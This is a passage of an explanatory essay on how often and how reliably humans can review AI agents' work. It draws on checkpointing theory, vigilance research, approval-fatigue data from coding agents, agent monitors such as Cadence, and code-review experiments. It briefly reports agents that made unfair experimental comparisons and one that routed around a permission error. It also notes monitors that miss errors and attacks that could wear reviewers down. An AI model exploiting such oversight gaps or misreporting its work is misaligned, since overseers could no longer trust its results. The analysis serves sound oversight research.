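The formula is an approximation that works when errors are rare. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) derives a more accurate version for crashes, which gives 2.1 hours instead of 2.2 with the values of *c* and λ above. The simple model broke down in Daly's simulation of a machine that crashed every 15 minutes and took five minutes to save.

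Because of the square root, an agent that makes a quarter as many errors needs half as many reviews. The exact interval matters little. Checking twice or half as often as the formula recommends increases the total time lost to reviews and errors by only 25%, which helps because nobody knows an agent's error rate precisely. As a rough guide, an agent with a 50% time horizon of forty hours would have a λ of about 0.017 per hour if its failure rate were constant, as in Ord's half-life model. With 15-minute reviews, T* would be about 5.4 hours of human working time, which the agent might get through much faster.

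In the model, an hour of the reviewer's time is worth the same as an hour of the agent's work. If the reviewer's hour is worth ten times as much, *c* becomes 2.5 and T* rises to 7.1 hours.

Long tasks take more time to review because there is more to read, but the added reading doesn't change how often to review them. Suppose a review takes a fixed 15 minutes plus three minutes of reading for each hour of work since the last review. Reading then takes three minutes per hour of work whatever the interval, so of the two, only the fixed 15 minutes affects T*.

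The best interval is shorter if the reviewer can tell that something is wrong but not where it started. The agent must then return to the last approved state and redo the whole interval, so an error wastes *T* hours instead of *T*/2. *Coping with silent errors in HPC applications* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2017) derives the interval for this case, √(c/λ), for computer errors that only a check can detect. In the example, that is about 1.6 hours.

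Zhou and colleagues tested a more detailed version of this trade-off on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents through tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Compared with one check at the end, their schedule of intermediate checks cut the average time per task from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred it. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. These results support the idea that checking partway can save time by limiting wasted work, but the tasks were short and had clear right answers, so the experiment doesn't test how the trade-off changes when the work is hard to judge.

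### When reviews miss errors

Now suppose that each review catches an existing error with probability *d*, independently of the other reviews. An error gets past 1/*d* − 1 reviews on average before one catches it, and each miss adds another *T* hours of wasted work. The cost per hour and the best interval become

c/T + λT(1/d − 1/2)

T* = √(c / (λ(1/d − 1/2)))

| Chance that a review catches the error | Best interval | Cost per hour of work |
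|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 50% | 1.3 hours | 23 minutes |
| 20% | 0.75 hours | 40 minutes |

A less reliable reviewer should therefore check more often. The figure for hours lost in the last row is somewhat too high, because the formula counts some wasted hours twice when two errors are present at once.

A reviewer who misses an error also approves a bad state, so the system must keep older saves. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) calculated the risk of having no good save left in a ten-day computation that keeps only its last three. The machine makes an error every 8.8 hours on average and takes about 18 minutes to detect it. When saving takes ten minutes, the most efficient schedule saves about every 100 minutes, and the chance that all three saves are bad when an error is detected is about 1 in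 2,600 over the whole run. If saving and restoring become ten times faster, the most efficient schedule saves about every 35 minutes, and the chance rises to one half because the three saves cover less time.

An agent system can avoid this by keeping many saves, which also helps the reviewer find where an error began. If an error stays visible once it appears, the reviewer can inspect the middle save to see which half the error began in, then repeat the search in that half. With 64 saves, this takes about six inspections.

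### Errors that the reviewer cannot recognise

The formula for imperfect reviews assumes that a reviewer who misses an error has a fresh chance of catching it next time. That is reasonable for lapses of attention, but a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error will miss it at every checkpoint.

A reviewer who misses errors through lapses of attention should check more often than a perfect reviewer, but one who cannot recognise some errors should check less often. Suppose again that a reviewer finds 70% of errors in one reading. If the misses are lapses of attention, the formula gives an interval of 1.6 hours. If the reviewer can never recognise the other 30%, reviews can reduce only the waste from the recognisable errors. These arrive at a rate of 0.07 per hour, so the best interval is √(0.5/0.07), or 2.7 hours.

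In this example, errors that the checker cannot recognise occur at a rate of 0.03 per hour. A forty-hour task has a 70% chance of containing at least one, and on average about 17 of the forty hours come after the first error. Checking every ten minutes would not change either figure.

Some errors get easier to see with time. *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* (Benoit, Herault and colleagues, 2025) studies numerical errors that start too small to detect and grow as a computation continues. If every error becomes detectable within a known number of steps, the computer can space its checks accordingly and keep two saves. A clean check then confirms that the older work is sound, but the newest steps may still contain errors too small to detect. An agent's mistake can also become easier to see with time. The longer the agent in the simulated company waited for a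 reply, the more suspicious its waiting looked.

This method needs a limit on how long an error can stay hidden. Without one, as Benoit and colleagues point out, a wrong result can pass every check and never be discovered. There is no such limit when the reviewer lacks the knowledge to spot an error, because the consequences of a subtle error may be as hard to recognise as the error itself.

### Errors that only appear across checkpoints

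A reviewer may also be right to approve each part of a task and still miss an error in the whole. In Zhou and colleagues' model, all earlier steps count as correct once the user has approved the current one. That assumption works for adding items to a shopping cart but can fail in research.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent comparing two ways of training a model. The agent ran the standard method once, then tried the alternative with 99 combinations of settings and kept the best result. Each run was fine on its own, but the alternative had many more chances to score well. A reviewer who saw only the latest batch of runs would have no reason to object.

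In another example, an agent hit a permission error and switched to a backup method for running its experiment. The backup worked, but it generated random numbers differently from the saved baseline, which made the comparison less fair. A reviewer could notice this only by comparing the new code with work from before the switch.

Rereading everything at each checkpoint would expose more of these problems, but over ten checkpoints the reviewer would read 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 intervals' worth of records instead of ten. The reviewer could instead reread a much shorter running list of important decisions, such as discarded data and changed measures, but someone has to recognise which decisions belong on it.

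### Changing the interval during a run

Checks at a fixed interval also come no sooner when a task shows signs of trouble. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, had one model check an AI agent's progress on 300 software bugs every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. The agent fixed 24% of the bugs it had failed to fix alone when it was checked every 3 steps, and 14% when it was checked every 15. For bugs it had already fixed alone, its success rate was at least 88% at every interval, so frequent checks mostly added cost.

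These results don't isolate the effect of catching errors. The monitor, GPT-5.2, gave the smaller agent, GPT-5-mini, advice at every check, so more checks also meant more help from a stronger model.

The Cadence system lengthens the interval between checks when a check finds nothing serious and returns to the shortest interval when it finds a serious problem. It can also discard a bad step before the agent carries it out. On a set of 300 bugs, one agent fixed 76 more with Cadence than without it, and another fixed 47 more.

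An adaptive schedule can still fail if the monitor misclassifies a serious error as sound work, because it will then wait longer before checking again. Wang, Ye and colleagues found a related weakness in an older monitor, LivePlan, which steps in when an agent's actions match fixed patterns. In 35 of 152 failed runs, it never stepped in. The agents in those runs had changed the wrong code, written faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem, without doing anything that looked unusual.

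### Choosing which decisions to show

Evidence-grounded oversight, which Sun and colleagues proposed in October 2026, aims to show a reviewer the decisions that matter, each linked to its evidence, instead of everything since the last checkpoint. Their software groups requests, actions and results into a graph with links back to the original record. A language model then reads the graph and identifies the decisions that the user should check.

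Sun and colleagues tested eight models on 300 software examples. In 100, they removed requirements from the instructions, and the model had to notice which choices were now unspecified. In another 100, they changed the program's behaviour in ways its existing tests didn't catch. The last 100 were real coding sessions, cut off just before a user objected to something the agent had done, and the model had to find the decision behind the objection.

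The graph improved most scores, but they remained modest. In the real sessions, the best models cited at least one correct piece of evidence 61% of the time with the graph and 55% without it. Length seemed to matter too. For three models reading the original record, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest. The graph raised the average for the longest third to about 53%. Longer sessions may also have contained harder decisions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the decline came from length alone.

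Sun and colleagues also traced these three models' failures when the models used the graph. The relevant evidence was in the model's input in every failure they examined from the real sessions, and in roughly 70% to 80% of those from the other two sets. Finding the right material was therefore only part of the problem. But a model can overlook a line in a very long input, so these failures don't all show a lack of understanding.

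False alarms limit how useful such a monitor would be. In a separate test on real sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna with the graph flagged 94% of the sessions that contained a decision worth showing, but also 84% of the sessions that didn't. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the first group and 16% of the second. If one session in twenty contained such a decision, only about 15% of GLM-5.3's alerts would be correct.

The evidence that this helps during a task is only illustrative. Sun and colleagues built the method into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran each of five research tasks once with it and once without. The system prompted a review when the agent was about to carry out a plan. It also prompted one before the agent reported back if, for example, a tool had failed or the agent had made ten tool calls. With these reviews, Codex told the user about the unequal number of trials and corrected the change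 in random numbers. In another task, it noticed that some of the extra training data came from the set used to score the model, and rejected the apparent improvement.

Five pairs of runs are too few to show how often the reviews would succeed, and Sun and colleagues didn't measure whether the reviews helped people make better decisions. Codex also reviewed its own work, so if it lacked the knowledge to recognise an error while working, it could miss the error in review too.

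## What repeated checking does to a human reviewer

The formulas for spacing reviews assume that the reviewer has the same chance *d* of catching an error at every check. If people get worse at checking the more they do it, frequent reviews take up time and also lower *d* for later checks. The drop could come from tiredness, from a long run of correct work that leads the reviewer to stop expecting errors, or from a gradual loss of the skill needed to recognise them.

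### Watching for rare signals

In the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then studied the problem in the laboratory by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such work to 30-minute shifts (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*). Psychologists call this drop the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a historical review, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging the observers to pay attention had no effect.

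A lower detection rate doesn't always mean that the observer has got worse at telling errors from correct work. Signal detection theory measures that ability, called sensitivity, as

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve. Suppose a reviewer finds 70% of errors and marks 10% of correct items as wrong, which gives a d′ of 1.8. An hour later, the reviewer finds only 50% of errors. If false alarms have also fallen, to about 3.5%, d′ is still 1.8, and the reviewer has only become more reluctant to report a doubtful case. If false alarms are still at 10%, d′ has dropped to 1.3, and the reviewer really is worse at telling the two apart.

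Researchers have argued since the 1960s about which of these happens. Some early researchers thought it depended on the event rate, which is the number of items that arrive per minute, with or without a signal. They thought observers mostly become more reluctant when items arrive slowly, and also lose sensitivity when items arrive fast. Klein and Feltmate give two reasons why the evidence for lost sensitivity is now disputed. Many experiments produced very few false alarms, which makes d′ hard to interpret. Observers who look away or daydream also report nothing for a while, and the resulting data look like a mixture of reluctance and lost sensitivity.

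People become more reluctant to report a signal when signals are rare. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report any row in which one disk was larger. The researchers varied the share of these target rows from 2% to 36%. Over the session, observers reported fewer targets and raised fewer false alarms, but their ability to tell targets from other rows did not decline. They became only slightly more reluctant to report targets, but the change was larger when targets were rare.

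Performance declines most over time when items arrive quickly or when the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard. Someone approving an agent's commands has to compare them from memory with instructions that may be hours old. But the agent waits for approval, so the reviewer can take as long as they like, whereas a laboratory signal disappears if the observer misses it.

Feedback reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an experiment in which people judged 900 items in 18 minutes. Their sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations of the individual changes without feedback, and by 0.40 with periodic feedback. People who approve an agent's actions seldom get such feedback, because a bad command that does no visible damage looks the same as a good one.

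### Mammograms and restaurant kitchens

Reading mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer, is more like expert review than watching a clock is. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial at 46 English screening centres, where two readers independently examine every woman's images in batches. For half of the batches, the second reader went through the images in the opposite order from the first. If readers miss more cancers as they tire, this should help the pair find more, because each reader would be fresh for the images the other reached last.

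The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. Pairs of readers found cancer at nearly the same rate whether they read in opposite orders (0.88% of women) or in the same order (0.87%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which excludes the 0.05-point improvement the researchers had planned the trial to detect. Pairs reading in opposite orders also didn't disagree more often.

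The median batch held only 35 women's images, so fatigue might still appear in longer sessions. In 2024, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the trial's data to follow readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which takes most readers over two hours. They found no fall in the share of cancers detected. Between the first case and the 200th, readers sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per case, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Most of the extra callbacks early in a session were false alarms.

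This analysis separates length from depth unusually well. The two readers saw the images in many batches in opposite orders, so harder cases at the end can't explain the pattern. The analysis doesn't rule out fatigue, because readers chose their own breaks and those who felt tired may have stopped. The confidence interval is also consistent with the odds of detecting a cancer falling by about a fifth over 200 cases.

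Other field studies are scarce, and their results are mixed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier ones, compared with hundreds of papers on the vigilance decrement. Radar operators' performance declined in one study but not in another, which had 16 operators. Airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour, taking breaks as they wanted, spotted as many simulated threats as screeners limited to 20 minutes. In Norway, 148 radiologists reading images from 610,104 women detected slightly fewer cancers as a session went on, about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 women over the first 100 cases. They also made about 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000, so they may simply have become more reluctant to call women back.

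Food-safety inspectors cited fewer violations as the day went on. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) analysed 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey, comparing the same inspector's reports on the same establishment on different occasions. With each further inspection in a day, inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations, so an inspector's fourth visit would produce about 9% fewer than the first. Nobody knows how many violations there were, but inspectors need evidence to cite one, so Ibanez and Toffel treat a lower count as a sign of missed violations.

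Tiredness is only part of the explanation. Inspectors cited 5.07% fewer violations when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. This looks more like wanting to go home than tiredness, although the effect was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the hour of the day. Expectations also seem to matter, because for every extra violation at one establishment, an inspector cited 1.51% more at the next.

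One reason for the contrast with mammography may be that finding a violation makes work for the inspector, who has to take measurements, wait to observe the staff and document the evidence. A mammogram reader who finds something suspicious marks the case and moves on. Another reason may be that English readers examine at least 5,000 cases a year and have their results audited. Neither study tested these explanations. If the extra work does explain the contrast, people who supervise agents may behave more like the food inspectors, since rejecting an agent's action often means working out what it should have done instead.

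### Approving an agent's actions

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93%.

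An approval rate can't show whether reviewers are paying attention. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is better evidence because it shows they don't accept everything. But plans may also give them more to object to.

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

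The drop from 17% to 5% looks like the effect of repetition, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue that builds up during a session can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it. The testers may have already had a habit of approving, or cared less because none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic was using the study to justify making its classifier the default, and the comparison between the classifier and the testers leaves out how often either blocked a safe command.

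People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who approved actions by hand let through 40% (96 of 238) of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. Each participant saw several such actions, which may have kept them suspicious, but the tasks and the kinds of bad action differed too much from Anthropic's for a fair comparison.

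Sometimes even an alert reviewer can't make an informed decision, because the approval prompt leaves out necessary information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

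Repeated approvals could mislead a system that learns from them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that they may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and don't show that the user wants the system to make the same choice next time. Attackers could also exploit the habit of approving. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests.

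Users supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. Blockchain News, reporting on an Anthropic study of Claude Code, says new users auto-approve all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* describes this as a move from reviewing each action to stepping in when needed.

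That may be a sensible use of attention, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch more errors. Users who turn off approval prompts can no longer refuse a bad action at the prompt and have to interrupt instead, so interruptions would rise even if they caught errors at the same rate. Their job also becomes more like that of Mackworth's observers, who had to notice a rare event without being asked about it. Many users may not watch for errors this way at all. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little monitoring while the agent worked, and relied more on restrictions set beforehand and review afterwards.

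### Confident reviewers who missed the defect

Approving a command takes a few seconds. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave people more time and more ways to check. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two more. In the other two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

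Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. When they missed it, they usually didn't know anything was wrong. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect.

Hardly anyone skipped checking altogether. Dissanayake and colleagues used the participants' messages, tests and edits to work out how far each attempt got:

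| Where the attempt failed | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied only on the automatic checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In one task, the code added up a customer's charges but wrongly ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The participant had to think of that test or spot the fault in the code.

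These were single functions, so participants had little to read. Most of the misses came from not knowing what to test or how to interpret the result, so this is mainly evidence about depth. Consistent with this, the share of silent defects fixed rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Effort also mattered. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. One participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant.

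People did better in the second half of the session, the opposite of what fatigue would cause. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them their results, and some realised that they had handed in faulty code. They made extra checks about as often as before, but the checks were better targeted and they understood the results more often. Practice may also have helped.

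A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is weak evidence at best, because the second figure comes from only six people and, overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

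The study also bears on what a human reviewer could add on longer tasks. Wang and colleagues, who cite it in their analysis of 95 failed agent runs, judged that in 31 of them a human reviewer could have seen the original error and had the power to correct it. Such a reviewer might still have let the error through. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people sometimes approved code even when their screen showed evidence of an error from a test they had written.

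### Tiredness, habit and lost skill

A tired reviewer should recover after a rest, but a rest may not cure a reviewer who has grown used to approving good work, because the agent's record will look just as good afterwards. Coming across an error should help such a reviewer, so an organisation could plant bad commands among an agent's requests, as airports already do by inserting images of simulated weapons among those of real bags.

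Anthropic's experiment can't separate these two causes, because each prompt a tester approved added work and was also more evidence that the agent could be trusted. A better test would give every reviewer the same number of prompts, vary how many were bad, and give half of the reviewers a break before the last one. If tiredness is the cause, the break should help, while if habituation is the cause, reviewers who have seen more bad prompts should catch more.

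Habituation is also partly reasonable. Under the rule for when approval is worthwhile, a check is worth less when bad commands are rarer. Suppose a careful look takes one minute and catches half of all bad commands. If one command in a hundred is bad, looking is worthwhile when a mistake would lose the user more than about three hours of work. If one in a thousand is bad, the threshold rises to about 33 hours. A user who skims the routine requests of a reliable agent may therefore be using time well. But someone who no longer reads the prompts can't tell which one would delete the customer database.

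Loss of skill takes longer and is harder to reverse. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to take over when it fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who oversee them. They draw on research about automation and on early studies of AI use, which report weaker critical thinking and less ability to notice anything abnormal. They also worry that beginners may never acquire the skill if an agent does the work they would have learned from.

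The direct evidence that overseeing agents has this effect is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper brings together other people's findings and doesn't test reviewers over time. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people before their experiment, and one said their coding skills were "getting rusty". But in the experiment, people who used agents often were no better or worse at fixing silent defects than people who seldom did. The study tested 36 participants in a single session each, so it could easily have missed a gradual decline. To detect one, researchers would need to test how well the same people judge code without help before and after months of delegating coding to agents.

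If the effect is real, long use of agents makes work deeper for the person who reviews it, because depth depends on what the reviewer knows. A programmer who could once see at a glance that a refund was missing might come to need a specialist's help. Rest and planted errors would do little to help that programmer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate overseers to protect their attention and, separately, find ways to preserve job skills. Preserving those skills would presumably mean having people do some of the work themselves.

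## Code review: large changes and hard-to-see defects

Programmers reviewed each other's code long before AI agents wrote any. In most software teams, a programmer submits a proposed change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it and decides whether to merge it into the shared code. Researchers can measure the true detection rate by planting defects in a change and counting how many of them reviewers find. They can also vary the amount of code and the kind of defect. Code review is therefore a good place to measure the effects of length (the volume of code to read) and depth separately, though most studies have let the two vary together.

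### The 400-line limit

A well-known rule is to review no more than 400 lines of code at once. It comes from a study at Cisco, which AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises. For ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to the company's teleconferencing software before it entered the shared code. The data covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines in changes longer than 200 lines, so the article calls 200 a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. It also advises reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after about an hour.

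The one-hour limit comes from dividing 400 lines by 400 lines an hour, so it isn't a separate finding. According to the article, performance in any concentrated work starts to drop after 60 to 90 minutes, but the English mammogram readers showed no fall in cancers detected over more than two hours.

Smart Bear, the company that sold Cisco its review tool, did the analysis, so it had a commercial interest in the results. The measure is a bigger problem. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so Smart Bear used the number found per line to judge how well people reviewed:

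defects found per line = defects present per line × detection rate

The number of defects found per thousand lines falls if reviewers miss more, but it also falls if large changes contain fewer defects per line. Suppose reviewers always find half of the defects. If 100 lines of new logic contain six defects, they find three, or 30 per thousand lines. If a 1,000-line change mostly moves old code and contains ten defects, they find five, or 5 per thousand lines. The second rate is one-sixth of the first, though the reviewers did equally well. Cisco's reviews averaged 1,280 lines, so some changes were very large, and much of them may have been routine edits.

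Smart Bear took a low defect count as a sign of poor reviewing in large changes, but as a sign of good code elsewhere in the same study. In about 15% of reviews, the author had added notes to the change beforehand, and reviewers then found hardly any defects. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had made the reviewers less careful. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and settled on the first explanation after seeing reviewers argue with the notes and think about other parts of the program. Smart Bear may be right in both cases, but a low count alone can't show whether the code was good or the reviewing was poor.

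The advice on speed has a similar weakness. A reviewer who finds a defect has to stop and describe it, so reviews that find many defects will be slower even if reading slowly doesn't help. The Cisco limits are sensible rules of thumb, but we can't tell from them how many defects reviewers missed.

### The same defect, first or last

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) planted defects in a code change and asked 106 developers to review it. The change had five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. One file was supposed to give a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. Another file lacked a "break" statement, so the program charged double for shipping to the UK. The researchers put one of these files first and the other last, and swapped them for about half of the participants.

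When the file with the discount defect came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. Fregnan and colleagues report this as 64% lower odds. Odds are the ratio of reviewers who found the defect to those who didn't, so they fell from 34:22 to 18:32. The detection rate fell by 41%. Later papers sometimes confuse odds with the detection rate. For example, *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) says developers were "64% less likely" to detect defects in the last file.

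When the missing "break" was in the first file, 26 of 50 reviewers found it, compared with 24 of 56 when it was in the last file. Chance could easily explain the difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

The discount result is unusually clean evidence about length because the defect, the code around it and the total amount of reading stayed the same, and only the amount of reading before the defect changed. The reviewers who saw the defect last presumably knew as much about discounts and "if" statements as those who saw it first. They probably gave the last file less attention, since participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. The change was roughly 250 lines long, well within Cisco's absolute maximum.

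Reviewers seem to be poor judges of this effect on themselves. Afterwards, 73% of participants said the position of the discount defect had not affected whether they found it. But in the *Breaking the Alphabet* survey of 1,355 developers, 64% worried that the order in which review tools list files might make them miss bugs.

Data from real projects point the same way, but much more weakly. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests that changed more than one file. Later bug fixes involved 56.7% of the files listed first and 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. The measure is rough, because it counts over half of all files as buggy. Review tools also list files alphabetically, so the files at the end may differ from those at the start.

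Each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%, so ten additional files would reduce them by about 60%. This suggests that reviewers gave each file less attention in larger pull requests, though a reviewer may also read a file carefully and have nothing to say, and files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Pull requests with around ten files, rather than the smallest ones, had the lowest rate of later bugs. The researchers suggest that very small pull requests may give reviewers too little context.

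### Defects spread across distant code

Reviewers can't see some defects by looking at one place in the code at a time. Researchers call these defects delocalized. For example, a function that moves a table column might take the old position followed by the new one, while a line elsewhere calls it with the new position first. Each line looks fine on its own, so a reviewer has to compare the two to see the mistake.

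Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, used this kind of defect to compare reviews of small and large changes. Fifty people, nearly all professionals, reviewed one small change and then two large ones, all from a text editor that none of the reviewers had worked on. The changes contained a few original defects and many planted ones. Participants had no time limit.

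| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Files changed | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Complexity (independent paths through the code) | 12 | 57 | 83 |
| Defects | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average detection rate | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Average review time | 8.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 26.9 minutes |
| Time per line | 16 seconds | 3 seconds | 7 seconds |

The averages in the table mix easy and hard defects, so Baum and colleagues also compared a single type, the swapped arguments described above. The small change contained one such defect, which reviewers found in 38 of 50 reviews (76%). Large change A contained two, and reviewers found each in only 8 to 10 of 25 reviews (32% to 40%), depending on the defect and on whether they reviewed that change second or third.

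The same people did all the reviews. Of the 38 who caught the swapped arguments in the small change, only 18 caught the first swap in the large change and 15 caught the second. They had just recognised this type of defect, so most of their misses were not due to ignorance of it, though the surrounding code may have been harder to understand.

It is less clear what did cause them. Reviewers spent much less time on each line of the large changes, which could explain much of the drop, although their time on the small change also included getting used to the program and the review tool. Baum and colleagues say they can't tell whether the reviewers were overloaded or decided that 490 lines weren't worth an hour of their time.

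The study also did not separate size from complexity because, as a footnote explains, the two usually rise together. Of its two large changes, A had twice as many lines as B but was less complex, partly because it moved a lot of existing code. Reviewers found 35% of the defects in each. A's extra length and B's extra complexity may have made defects about equally hard to find, but the changes also contained different defects, so this is only a hint.

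Although the small review always came first, tiredness probably wasn't the main reason people missed swapped arguments in the large ones. They missed most of these defects in their first large review and did about as badly in their second, even though they spent only 21 minutes on the second, compared with 30 on the first. The dropouts may matter more, because less skilled or less patient reviewers might have had even more trouble with the large changes. Of the 92 people who submitted the small review, 42 didn't finish the other two or were left out of the analysis, and those who dropped out had on average found fewer defects in the small review.

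Baum and colleagues also measured working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. Forty-five participants tried to remember a series of letters while solving a sum after each one. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the number of delocalized defects they found and −0.01 with the number of other defects, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Good working memory seemed to help somewhat with finding defects that spanned distant code.

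Review time predicted success better than memory did. Each extra 15 minutes of reviewing was associated with about one more defect found, though some of that time was spent writing up the defects. If more time does help reviewers find defects, the large changes were mainly slow to check rather than impossible.

Delocalized defects are hard to classify as a problem of either length or depth. Swapped arguments are a shallow mistake, since anyone who sees the two relevant lines side by side can spot it. In a large change, those lines may be hundreds of lines apart, so the reviewer has to remember one while reading the other, or suspect a problem and go back to check. The length of the change makes the comparison harder, even though it requires no more expertise.

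A review tool could help by showing related code together. Baum and colleagues tested this by giving each reviewer different arrangements of the large changes. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with the arrangements that theory predicted would be better, and 7.0 with the others. The results varied too much between reviewers for the difference to be statistically significant.

### Splitting one change into two

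Many teams ask programmers to separate unrelated edits. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), di Biase and colleagues tested whether this helps reviewers. The 28 participants, developers and students, first got to know a small Pac-Man game by adding features to it. They then reviewed about 100 lines that gave one of the enemies a new way of moving and also reorganised a method that all the enemies used. Half received both parts in one pull request, and the other half received them separately.

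| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Splitting the change didn't help people find more defects, but with 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a sizeable improvement.

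The false alarms came from misunderstanding how the code fitted together. One reviewer complained that a variable was never used, but it controlled how many times a loop ran. Another thought that only one class used a method that related classes also used. People who got a single pull request also explored the surrounding code less. Separating the two purposes could plausibly prevent such confusion, but this result needs repeating because it rests on only seven false alarms and the researchers ran several tests without adjusting for their number.

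Both groups read the same 100 lines, so the experiment tested ways to organise the reading and provides little evidence about long changes.

### How people review changes written by AI

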